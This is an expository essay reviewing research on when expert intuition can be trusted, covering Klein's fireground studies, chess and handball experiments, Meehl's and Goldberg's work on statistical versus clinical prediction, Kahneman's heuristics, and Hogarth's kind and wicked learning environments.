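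The pumping-station fire broke out in midwinter, when an oil tank ruptured and ignited. Crews came from six small towns, and none had seen anything like it. They spent two days unsure what to do and took the third off to plan. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what to do. Leaving this fire out raises the share of matches from 81 to 87 per cent. But the fire is good evidence for Klein's theory, because experienced officers who had no pattern for it had to deliberate like novices. They made most of these decisions in groups, though, and people who decide together have to discuss their options, so inexperience with such fires may not be the only reason they deliberated.

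The count of decision points is less reliable because it depended partly on the interviewer's prompting. Klein and colleagues defined a decision point as a moment when someone could have acted differently, even if the officer saw no alternative at the time. If an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewer asked what a foolish novice might have considered, and sometimes suggested an option. Each alternative found this way added a decision that the officer had made without comparing options. If 60 of the 127 matches existed only because of such prompting, excluding them would leave 96 decisions. The officers would have deliberated in 18 of these, or 19 per cent instead of 12, and matching would still account for 70 per cent.

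The researchers also depended on the officers' memories. Eleven of the incidents had happened more than three years earlier, and a decision can seem more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time. They coded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. They later acknowledged that their times left out how long the officers spent sizing up the scene, which was often a more important part of the decision than choosing an action. They read and criticised each other's coding but did not formally measure their agreement. In a later study that Klein cites, coders agreed 87 to 94 per cent of the time, so this kind of coding can be reliable.

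Above all, nobody scored the decisions for accuracy. Klein and colleagues noticed some errors of judgement, but they were studying how officers made decisions. They offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

Klein argues against the idea that the officers compared options unconsciously. He says that anyone who believes this has to prove it, that the officers firmly denied it, and that people are unlikely to manage an analytical strategy in less than a minute. His last point applies to fully scoring many options. It doesn't rule out a quick choice between two, because five of the ten deliberated decisions outside the pumping station took less than a minute.

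### Other fields

Klein's 1993 chapter sets the fireground result beside later studies of non-routine decisions, and the later shares are much lower.

| Group | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire command teams | 110 | 51% |
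| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The original study included trivial decisions, so some of its well-known 80 per cent comes from easy cases. The second fireground study counted only non-routine command decisions. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, gives 80 to 90 per cent as the general range for fire commanders, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 per cent in his earlier table. However, the coders in these studies may have undercounted recognition, because they classed a decision as analytic if they saw any sign of a comparison, even one that the person had abandoned.

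Experienced commanders used recognition more than novices did, as Klein's theory predicts, but the two groups made only 81 decisions in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The engineers are more informative because they were under no time pressure and still made 60 per cent of their difficult decisions by recognition. Time pressure is therefore not the only reason experts skip comparing options.

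Naval officers appear to compare options even less. Klein reports a study of real air-defence incidents on American cruisers with the Aegis combat system, in which commanding officers and their tactical officers compared options less than 5 per cent of the time. Other researchers found comparison was rare among airline crews in a simulator and British Army officers on exercises. These replications support Klein's account of how experts decide, but they don't show that the decisions were good. The US Navy took up this line of research after 1988, when the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down.

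### How good is the first option?

In chess, researchers can score the options a player considers. Klein and three colleagues did this in a 1995 experiment, which he describes in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*. They gave sixteen skilled players four difficult positions each, asked them to think aloud, and noted the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the moves they thought playable, which were 20 of the 124 legal moves. Of the 64 first moves, 41 (64 per cent) had earned points, compared with 16 per cent expected for moves picked at random. A player who thought of moves at random would need about five tries on average to find a playable one.

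Random choice is easy to beat, though, because most legal moves in chess are pointless and a modest club player would never consider them. More than a third of the skilled players' first moves earned no points, so Klein's claim that an expert's first option is usually satisfactory held about two times in three, in positions chosen to be difficult. The claim is also only that the first option is satisfactory, not that it is the best, and Jerad Moxley later found that players' final moves were better than their first.

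Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested a similar idea in team handball in *Take The First* (2003). They showed players scenes from games and asked for the first option that came to mind, then any others, then a final choice. Players kept their first option in about 60 per cent of cases. Johnson and Raab proposed that an experienced player thinks of options roughly in order of quality, stops after a few and picks the first. If so, a longer list mostly adds worse options, and a player who keeps thinking may switch from a good option to a worse one. According to Buszard (2013), players did decide better when they had generated few options.

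The difficulty of the scene could also explain that correlation. In an easy scene, players may think of one obvious option that is also correct, while in a confusing one they may think of several and make more mistakes. The pattern may also depend on what players can see. Murphy and colleagues found that generating more options was associated with worse performance when players watched video, but not when they watched an animation without the opponent's postural cues.

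Other handball studies have had mixed results. *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 players, found that those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts were also the most intuitive, so their skill may explain the result. Hinz (2023) found that elite players took extra time in a more realistic test.

The benefit of taking the first option may be limited to very strong players. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) gave 34 chess players four positions, with 15 seconds to choose a move and another 45 to write down other candidates. The ten masters, all rated 2400 or above, came up with better moves as their first candidates than as their second or third. The other 24 players showed no such pattern, although 14 of them were rated between 2000 and 2400. Many of these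 players listed few candidates, so Medvegy and colleagues could have missed a small effect. The masters listed slightly more candidates than the others, although the theory predicted fewer.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players of lower average strength. The players kept their first move only 37 per cent of the time, and it was not reliably better than their later candidates. First moves scored 2.3 on average, on a scale where 2 is an inaccurate move that might cause problems and 3 is a move that holds the balance. Both experiments used the same four positions, which is too few to establish how strong a player must be to benefit from taking the first option, but the results suggest that being a good player is not enough. This is a problem for the fireground study, whose officers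 qualified as experts by rank and years of service.

### Is mental simulation deliberation?

Klein accepts that an expert is deliberating when she checks her plan by imagining it, as Evans and Stanovich's definition implies. In his 2008 article he calls the model a blend of intuition and analysis. He says that pattern matching alone would be too risky, because it sometimes suggests a flawed action, and that full analysis would be too slow for a fire.

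This narrows Klein's disagreement with people who favour deliberation. His evidence is that experts rarely compare actions, but they could still deliberate at length about a single action. The fireground figures can't show how much the officers deliberated, because Klein and colleagues put officers who acted at once in the same category as officers who first imagined the result. The 81 per cent is therefore not the share of decisions made without deliberation.

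When a situation is unclear, Klein says, experts may also compare explanations by constructing a story for each and judging which is more plausible. They can go wrong if they fail to imagine the true explanation. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner over Israeli-held territory. At first he was willing to believe that it had strayed off course, but then it seemed to prepare to land and instead fled west. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, could not, and had the plane forced down. It was a civilian flight that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein uses the case as an example of recognition at work and thinks it is hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight. But the general had treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one.

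Klein thinks that comparing options still makes sense for novices, for people who have plenty of time or must justify their choice to others, and for problems that involve heavy computation or need the best possible answer. A comparison helped the Denver police choose a type of bullet that both officers and citizens could accept. Klein also warns against satisficing when a commander is trying to anticipate an enemy. The commander needs to find the worst thing the enemy might do, which may not be the first plausible plan that comes to mind.

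## The case for rules and checks over expert impressions

Klein's interviews recorded how fire officers made decisions, but nobody scored the decisions. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared how accurately trained people and a statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether released prisoners would break parole. The people did better in only one study, and a later check of its statistics changed that result to a tie.

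### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl asked how best to combine the information available about a case. In clinical prediction, a person combines it in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula, a table or a simple count combines it, and the same information always gives the same answer. Both methods can use impressions as well as hard data, as long as someone records the impressions as ratings.

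The earliest comparison in Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) is a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, crime and earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, even though they left many cases undecided.

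Extra information did not necessarily help. A 1943 study by Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, as well as more test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

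In 1941 Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 ratings were impressionistic, such as whether a patient's character was "oral-erotic", and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff were right for about 45 per cent. Psychiatrists made ratings of this kind anyway, so the scale's advantage probably came largely from how it combined them.

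*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed studies of health and behaviour published since the 1920s. Kahneman and Klein give the counts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which they wrote together to find out where they disagreed.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
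| Clinicians clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

A difference counted as clear if, for example, one method was correct 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, and in some versions of the analysis the share of comparisons in which they were clearly better fell to a third.

Clinicians matched the formula in nearly half the studies. Grove and Meehl credit these ties to the formula because it is cheaper to use, which is fair only once somebody has built it. Their stronger argument is that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, while in no study did the formula have the extra information. The eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, so there is no known specialty in which clinicians reliably do better. Experience also made little difference to how clinicians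 compared with the formula. If these clinicians had been learning useful patterns as chess players do, the most experienced should have narrowed the gap.

### A model of the judge

A formula might do better than a judge because it weights each fact better. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether formulas could do better without that advantage by building them from the judges' own weights.

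Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had read 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg compared these ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

For each psychologist, he then used regression to find the 11 weights that best reproduced her ratings. He did not use the diagnoses for this step, so the model was only a simplified copy of how she read the test. Finally, he used the model to rate the patients and compared those ratings with the diagnoses too.

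Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. A typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and a typical model's correlated .31. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. Psychologists at the time thought that reading this test well depended on complex patterns among the scales, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

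An invented example shows how a rule copied from an expert's judgements can predict better than the expert. A psychologist rates five patients to predict how long each will spend in hospital next year. Without realising it, she follows a rule of doubling the number of past admissions and adding the symptom score. But her mood and attention vary, so her ratings stray from the rule.

| Patient | Past admissions | Symptom score | Her rule | Her rating | Weeks in hospital |
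|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

Five patients make ten pairs. Her ratings put six pairs in the right order, while her rule puts nine in the right order and fails only on C and D. The rule has no lapses because it applies the same weights to every patient. A lapse can occasionally improve a rating by luck, but over many patients random lapses lower her accuracy because they are unrelated to the patients. They also tend to cancel out when a researcher fits weights to hundreds of her ratings, so the fitted weights come close to her rule.

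Goldberg could estimate how much accuracy his psychologists lost in this way. A judge's accuracy equals her model's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between her ratings and the model's, plus a term for anything useful that the model leaves out. With his averages, the first part is .31 × .77, or .24, and the second is about .05, which together come close to the observed .28. The psychologists' inconsistency in applying their own rules therefore lowered their accuracy by about .07, while their sense of complex patterns raised it by about .05.

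Kahneman and Klein think random inconsistency is the only plausible explanation. It is probably the main one, and they cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the same effect across many studies of judgement. But a psychologist might also consistently apply a mistaken idea about patterns. A model of her judgements would remove that error too, so Goldberg's comparison can't separate it from random inconsistency.

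Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and modelling them brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already cancelled out individual lapses. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every case. The gain from modelling a typical psychologist was also small, and even the best weights for predicting the diagnoses reached a correlation of only .46, so nobody could have diagnosed these patients well from a weighted sum of their test scores.

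### Simple rules

Goldberg also tested a formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others, all with equal weight. It reached .44, nearly matching the best regression on all 11 scales. Robyn Dawes argued for equal weights more generally in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples is the Denver police's choice of bullet.

Equal weights can do so well because regression partly fits its weights to chance patterns in the data. In Goldberg's smallest sample, of 42 patients, the best regression reached .66, compared with .46 for the whole group. Most of that improvement was probably due to chance, since even a regression on 11 columns of random numbers would typically reach about .5 with so few patients. Weights fitted to those 42 patients would do worse on new patients. The equal weights, which were not fitted to that sample, gave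 .46 there, about the same as for the whole group.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used this weakness of regression to defend heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore some of the information. People can use one of them, take-the-best, to judge which of two cities is larger. A person starts with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If only one city is, she picks it and stops. Otherwise she tries the next cue. In 1999, Gigerenzer and his colleagues published tests on twenty real-world problems. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases slightly better on average, with far fewer cues.

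So a doctor who decides on two cues and ignores ten others may be deciding well. But take-the-best is itself a rule, with a fixed order of cues and a fixed stopping point, so these tests don't support impressions over rules. Someone who followed it only roughly would lose accuracy, as Goldberg's psychologists did. Simpler rules are not always better. Among the formulas Grove and Meehl reviewed, weighted sums gave the best results, ahead of unweighted sums. Fitting weights is probably worthwhile when there are many past cases to learn from.

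### Finding the cues

Klein's reply to Meehl is that a formula can't use a cue until someone has identified it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular babies and drew out a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of signs of infection in adults. A statistician building a formula from the textbooks would have left out some of these cues and might have weighted others in the wrong direction.

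Meehl's side can accept a role for experts. Burgess relied on expert opinion to decide which facts were favourable, and Goldberg thought experts' proper job was to discover new cues and better ways of combining them. Grove and Meehl object only when clinicians say they "use both" methods. Both methods are useful in research, but when a parole board has a file on one prisoner, it has to combine the facts either by formula or by judgement.

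Even with good cues, a formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change. Personal loans met these requirements, and Kahneman and Klein report that formulas have largely replaced loan officers, making decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. A fire commander outside a burning building has no such formula. Meehl's evidence is a reason for him to be modest about his judgement, but he has no better method to use.

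Klein and his colleagues also usually compare experts with novices or less respected peers, while Meehl's followers compare them with the best use anyone could make of the same information. An experienced clinician who is right 65 per cent of the time is more accurate than a novice at 55 per cent but less accurate than a formula at 70 per cent. A hospital can use the first comparison to choose which clinician should interpret the tests, but it needs the second to decide whether to use a formula instead.

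### Answering an easier question

Inconsistency scatters judgements in all directions. Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied errors that push many people's judgements in the same direction.

In one of their examples, people guess the grade point average of Julie, who is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at the age of four. Most people quickly think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. If the average grade is 3.0 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above the mean, an equally impressive grade would be 3.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8. That would be the best guess if early reading and university grades were perfectly correlated, but they are only weakly related. If the correlation is .3, the best guess is 3.0 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.24. The weaker the evidence, the closer a prediction should be to the average, which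 statisticians call regression to the mean.

Kahneman called the process behind this error attribute substitution. Someone asked a hard question (how good are Julie's grades?) answers an easier one (how impressive was her reading?) and reports the answer on the scale of the hard one, usually without noticing the switch. An interviewer asked to predict how well an applicant will do the job may judge how well she came across instead.

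The same substitution can make people ignore how common something is, an error Meehl also saw in clinicians. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. If a sketch is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the chance that it describes an engineer is about 90 per cent in the first group and 63 per cent in the second. But people gave almost the same answers in both conditions. They seem to have judged how much the person sounded like an engineer.

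### The illusion of validity

Kahneman had made such predictions himself in 1955, when he was a young lieutenant in the Israeli army and helped assess candidates for officer training. In one test, according to Big Think, eight candidates with no appointed leader had to get a telephone pole over a wall without letting it touch the ground. Two psychologists watched to see who took charge, who cooperated and who merely boasted. Kahneman felt that he could see each candidate's character and tell how the man would perform in training and in combat.

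Each month, staff at the officer school told the psychologists how the candidates were doing. Each time, Kahneman recalled, "our ability to predict performance at the school was negligible" (quoted in the Davidson Institute's *Daniel Kahneman Psychologist Who Transformed Economic Thinking*). Yet he felt just as sure of his judgement of the next candidate, an unjustified confidence he named the illusion of validity. Meehl's book, which he read the same year, helped him understand what had happened.

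Later research found that the army's selection board did somewhat better, with correlations of about .20 to .40 between its forecasts and the results. Experienced assessors then predicted final grades for more than 200 successful candidates. They knew how weak these correlations were, so they should have predicted very few extreme grades, but they forecast the top two grades as often as the school awarded them.

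Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor. A candidate who speaks loudly, gives orders and stands at the front consistently looks like a leader. But these may be three signs of the same self-assurance, so the assessor learns little more from all three than from one.

### Why good and bad impressions feel alike

The nurse senses that a baby is ill because she has seen many sick babies and learned what usually followed. The guess about Julie comes from a general heuristic, which anyone can apply without having learned how early readers turn out. Kahneman and Klein agree that impressions based on specific experience deserve more trust, although heuristics often give good answers too.

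A correct intuition feels the same as one produced by a poor heuristic. Kahneman and Klein write that there is "no subjective marker" to separate them. In both cases, one answer comes automatically from memory, with no indication of its source. Within the same hour, a psychiatrist may recognise a relapse from long experience, then predict the same patient's next five years from how sympathetic he seems, and feel equally sure of both judgements.

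People often don't check their impressions, even when they easily could. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. Adding up the prices quickly shows that this is wrong, since the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Yet about half the students at some of the best American universities got it wrong, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective ones.

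Deliberation can also start from a biased set of examples. Before estimating the average price of a German car, some people are asked whether it is more or less than $100,000, and others whether it is more or less than $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the first group's estimates to be about $35,000 higher. The larger number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the smaller one makes them think of Volkswagens. They then estimate carefully from a skewed sample of cars and deny that the first question influenced them.

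A useful check must therefore add something that the first impression left out. Klein's premortem, which Kahneman also recommends, asks a team to imagine that its plan has failed disastrously. Each member has two minutes to write down why, which brings out doubts that people might otherwise have kept to themselves. Kahneman and Klein advise deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition by asking whether her field offers reliable cues and whether she has had a fair chance to learn them. They would disregard how confident she feels.

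## Which environments make experience trustworthy

Kahneman and Klein derive their two conditions, reliable cues and a fair chance to learn them, from Simon's view that intuition is recognition. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies had both. Someone who picks individual shares lacks reliable cues, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a fire commander's feeling that a building is unsafe more than a trader's feeling about a share, however confident the trader is.

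### Validity and certainty

Environmental validity is the strength of the stable relation between observable cues and outcomes in a field. A field can have high validity and still involve a lot of uncertainty. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because players can learn to recognise favourable bets, even though good players often lose.

Suppose a player has seen six cards, four of them hearts, and one card is still to come. She will win the hand if it is a heart and lose otherwise. The pot holds $120, and she must pay $20 to stay in. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so she will lose about 80 per cent of the time. But she should still pay, because staying in gains her (9/46 × 120) − (37/46 × 20), or about $7.40 on average. Even after a hundred such bets, she would have about a one in ten chance of having lost money overall. She needs long experience to learn from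 results this noisy, and one evening's winnings are a poor measure of how well she played.

The second condition is a fair chance to learn, with enough practice and quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed varies. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either, while one estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours. Firefighters lack this chance when a skyscraper's structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Steel weakens in a regular way as it heats, but hardly any crew has seen enough such fires to learn the signs.

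Meeting both conditions may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003), in which baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. This example seems to conflict with their claim that talented people will eventually develop skill wherever there are valid cues and good feedback. The scouts' feedback may have been worse than it seemed, because a player they rejected for his looks might never have had the chance to prove them wrong.

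### Two lists of professions

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that whether a field has skilled experts depends largely on the task. Kahneman and Klein later reproduced his lists of fields with and without such experts.

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
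| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

People in the first group mostly judge things that don't change during the judgement, while people in the second mostly predict human behaviour. The first group's problems recur, the outcomes are fairly predictable, and they find out when they are wrong. A laboratory can check a soil judge's verdict within days, but an admissions officer waits years to see how a student does, and by then much else has happened to the student.

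Shanteau used this contrast to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had studied fields such as physics. So some of the dispute between Simon's followers and Meehl's comes from which professions they studied.

The lists cannot show which feature matters most, because the features tend to occur together. Test pilots do well even though an aircraft in flight is not static, so static material is probably helpful but not necessary. The standards also differ between occupations. A chess master only has to beat weaker players, while a stockbroker has to beat a market full of other professionals and could fail despite knowing far more than a novice.

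### Skilled at one task and not at the next

Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals, including nurses, physicians and auditors, are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a firm will do well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced, which also depends on what other investors already expect.

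Tasks can differ in their feedback as much as in their cues. A psychotherapist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a remark but may never hear how he is doing five years later, so she can become skilled at choosing her words without learning to predict long-term outcomes. Because she uses the same knowledge of the same patient for both tasks, her confidence in choosing her words easily carries over to her predictions.

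Validity therefore depends more on the task than on the profession. Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity", but that description is too broad to help a patient decide whether to trust a particular prognosis.

### Political forecasts

The best-known evidence on experts in an unpredictable field comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. At a 1984 meeting of a committee on American-Soviet relations, he noticed that Cold War experts contradicted one another and dismissed equally qualified colleagues. Mack's *Generalists in Foresight* reports that Tetlock then spent twenty years collecting 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than twelve years in their specialties. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes for each question, such as economic growth below 1.75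 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between.

In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the environment, arguing that history is too complex to forecast and calling the task "simply impossible". They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

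Tetlock's later work suggests that this goes too far. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

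Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead was larger over longer periods. The researchers suspect that their questions were easier than those about faster-moving events and their forecasters were unusually good. The result also depends on very few events. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war instead.

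These specialists could hardly have learned from feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts, since a career is long enough for one or two at most. Open Philanthropy adds that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check a forecast may no longer be reliable when the forecast comes due. The specialists presumably reasoned from what they knew about each country's technology and enemies. If so, their forecasts are evidence that knowledge is valuable, but not that quick recognition is.

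### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (2002), calls an environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game* (2015), his example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who can find out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right.

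Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of a wicked environment, which he took from Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. He infected many of them this way, and their illness seemed to confirm his intuition. More experience would have made him more confident and led him to infect more patients.

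Unlike the share trader, who has no stable pattern to learn, the typhoid doctor had a very stable one, in which patients he suspected of having typhoid later developed it. But they did so only because he infected them when he touched them. He could have discovered this by washing his hands, or by not touching some of the patients he suspected, and seeing whether they still fell ill.

People can also fail to learn because they never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Hogarth traces this point to work he published with Hillel Einhorn in 1978. It applies even to Klein's fire commanders. A commander whose plan puts out the fire learns that the plan was good enough, but not whether another plan would have saved one more floor. Experience could therefore teach him to recognise workable plans but not the best ones.

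The problem is worse in selection, because the judge sees results only for the people she accepts. Suppose a recruiter interviews 100 applicants and hires 20, of whom 16 do well. She concludes that she is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows three situations that would all look the same to her.

| | Skilled | No skill | Worse than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired and did well | 16 | 16 | 16 |
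| Hired and did badly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rejected, would have done well | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Rejected, would have done badly | 72 | 16 | 8 |
| Success rate if she had hired at random | 24% | 80% | 88% |

She sees only the first two rows. If she is skilled, 10 per cent of the people she rejected would have done well. If she has no skill, 80 per cent would have, and she could have done equally well by choosing at random. She could not find out which is true by interviewing another thousand people. Hiring ten of the rejected applicants at random would help a great deal, since about one should do well if she is skilled and about eight if she is not, but few employers want to pay people they expect to fail.

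Her own actions can also mislead her. Suppose half of all applicants would do well without training and 80 per cent would do well with it. If she hires at random and trains everyone she hires, she will again see 80 per cent succeed. She may credit her eye for talent, but like the typhoid doctor she helped make her prediction come true, in her case by training the people she hired.

### Matching the method to the task

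Even in a field with valid cues and good feedback, an expert has to choose between intuition and analysis for a particular problem. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues compared the two in the same people in *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987). Their technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

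Twenty-one highway engineers each spent about 20 hours judging how attractive and safe 40 rural roads in Colorado were, and how many vehicles an hour each could carry. They made each judgement in three ways, first by watching film of the road, which was meant to encourage intuition, then by reading bar graphs of its features, and finally by writing a formula. The researchers compared the judgements of attractiveness with the ratings of 91 citizens, those of safety with seven years of accident records, and those of capacity with the standard calculation.

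Hammond's theory places tasks on a scale. Intuition should suit tasks at one end, such as judging attractiveness, which have many overlapping visual cues and no known rule for combining them. Analysis should suit tasks at the other end, such as calculating capacity, which have a few measured cues and a known rule.

With the film or the graphs, 11 of 20 engineers judged capacity more accurately than with their own formula, as did 11 of 21 for safety but only 3 of 21 for attractiveness. Hammond and colleagues correctly conclude that analysis is not always best, but this comparison sets one method against two. If all three methods had been equally good, about two-thirds of the engineers would have done better with the film or the graphs by chance. The formulas were therefore the most accurate method more often than chance would predict on all three questions. The engineers also wrote their formulas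 last, after judging the same roads twice.

The formulas sometimes produced very large errors. One engineer meant to give some features of a road a weight of .08 but wrote .8, which ruined his safety estimates. Another added an extra minus sign, so his estimates of capacity tended to be high when the true figure was low. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller slip, he went from the worst of the group to the best.

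The formulas did best on attractiveness, where the theory predicted that intuition would do best. The engineers did not know how to calculate beauty, so most of them added up the features. The citizens' ratings also followed a weighted sum almost perfectly, and a formula applies a sum consistently, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did. Over all nine conditions, engineers were somewhat more accurate when their way of thinking matched the task, but the report calls the relationship weak. *Intuitions about intuition* cites the 1987 paper as showing that people perform best when their thinking matches the task, which is a stronger claim than the 1984 figures support.

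Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut*, tested people with high and low expertise on two tasks that are hard to break into steps, one about basketball and the other about telling real designer handbags from fakes. Some participants had to decide intuitively and others analytically. According to Hodges's press release for Rice University, people with more expertise did better than novices when both used intuition, but not when both used analysis. The experts did about as well either way, so analysis seems to have helped the novices.

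Medical Xpress' *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (2012) went further than this and drew from the study the advice to trust one's gut. The experts did not lose accuracy by using intuition, but they did not gain any either. Dane also says that intuition is less suited to tasks with predetermined steps, such as mathematics problems. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because neither of his tasks had predetermined steps.

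Hogarth's more useful approach is to choose between intuition and analysis by comparing the errors each is likely to produce. Intuition may be biased. In analysis, a person may not know the right rule or may misapply it, and both errors become more likely as the problem gets more complex. Intuition is therefore the better choice when its bias is small and the analysis is difficult. The road results fit this account better than a simple match between method and task, because adding up features is easy even when the question is about beauty.

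Using both methods can catch errors that either would miss alone. In one of Hogarth's examples, a shopper who expects to pay around $100 hears that her groceries come to $2,376.53. Her estimate is too rough to replace the till but good enough to reveal a misplaced decimal point. The engineer with the extra minus sign might have found his mistake by trying his formula on two or three roads he knew.

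### What Kahneman and Klein still dispute

Kahneman and Klein agree on the two conditions but differ on what to do when a situation only partly meets them. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that big corporate decisions, such as acquisitions, are not high-validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier and would trust experts mainly on problems they have handled many times, as a surgeon has with a common operation, because he thinks experts do not know exactly where their expertise ends. In their joint article, Klein reports that in his experience engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because they soon face the consequences of a mistake.

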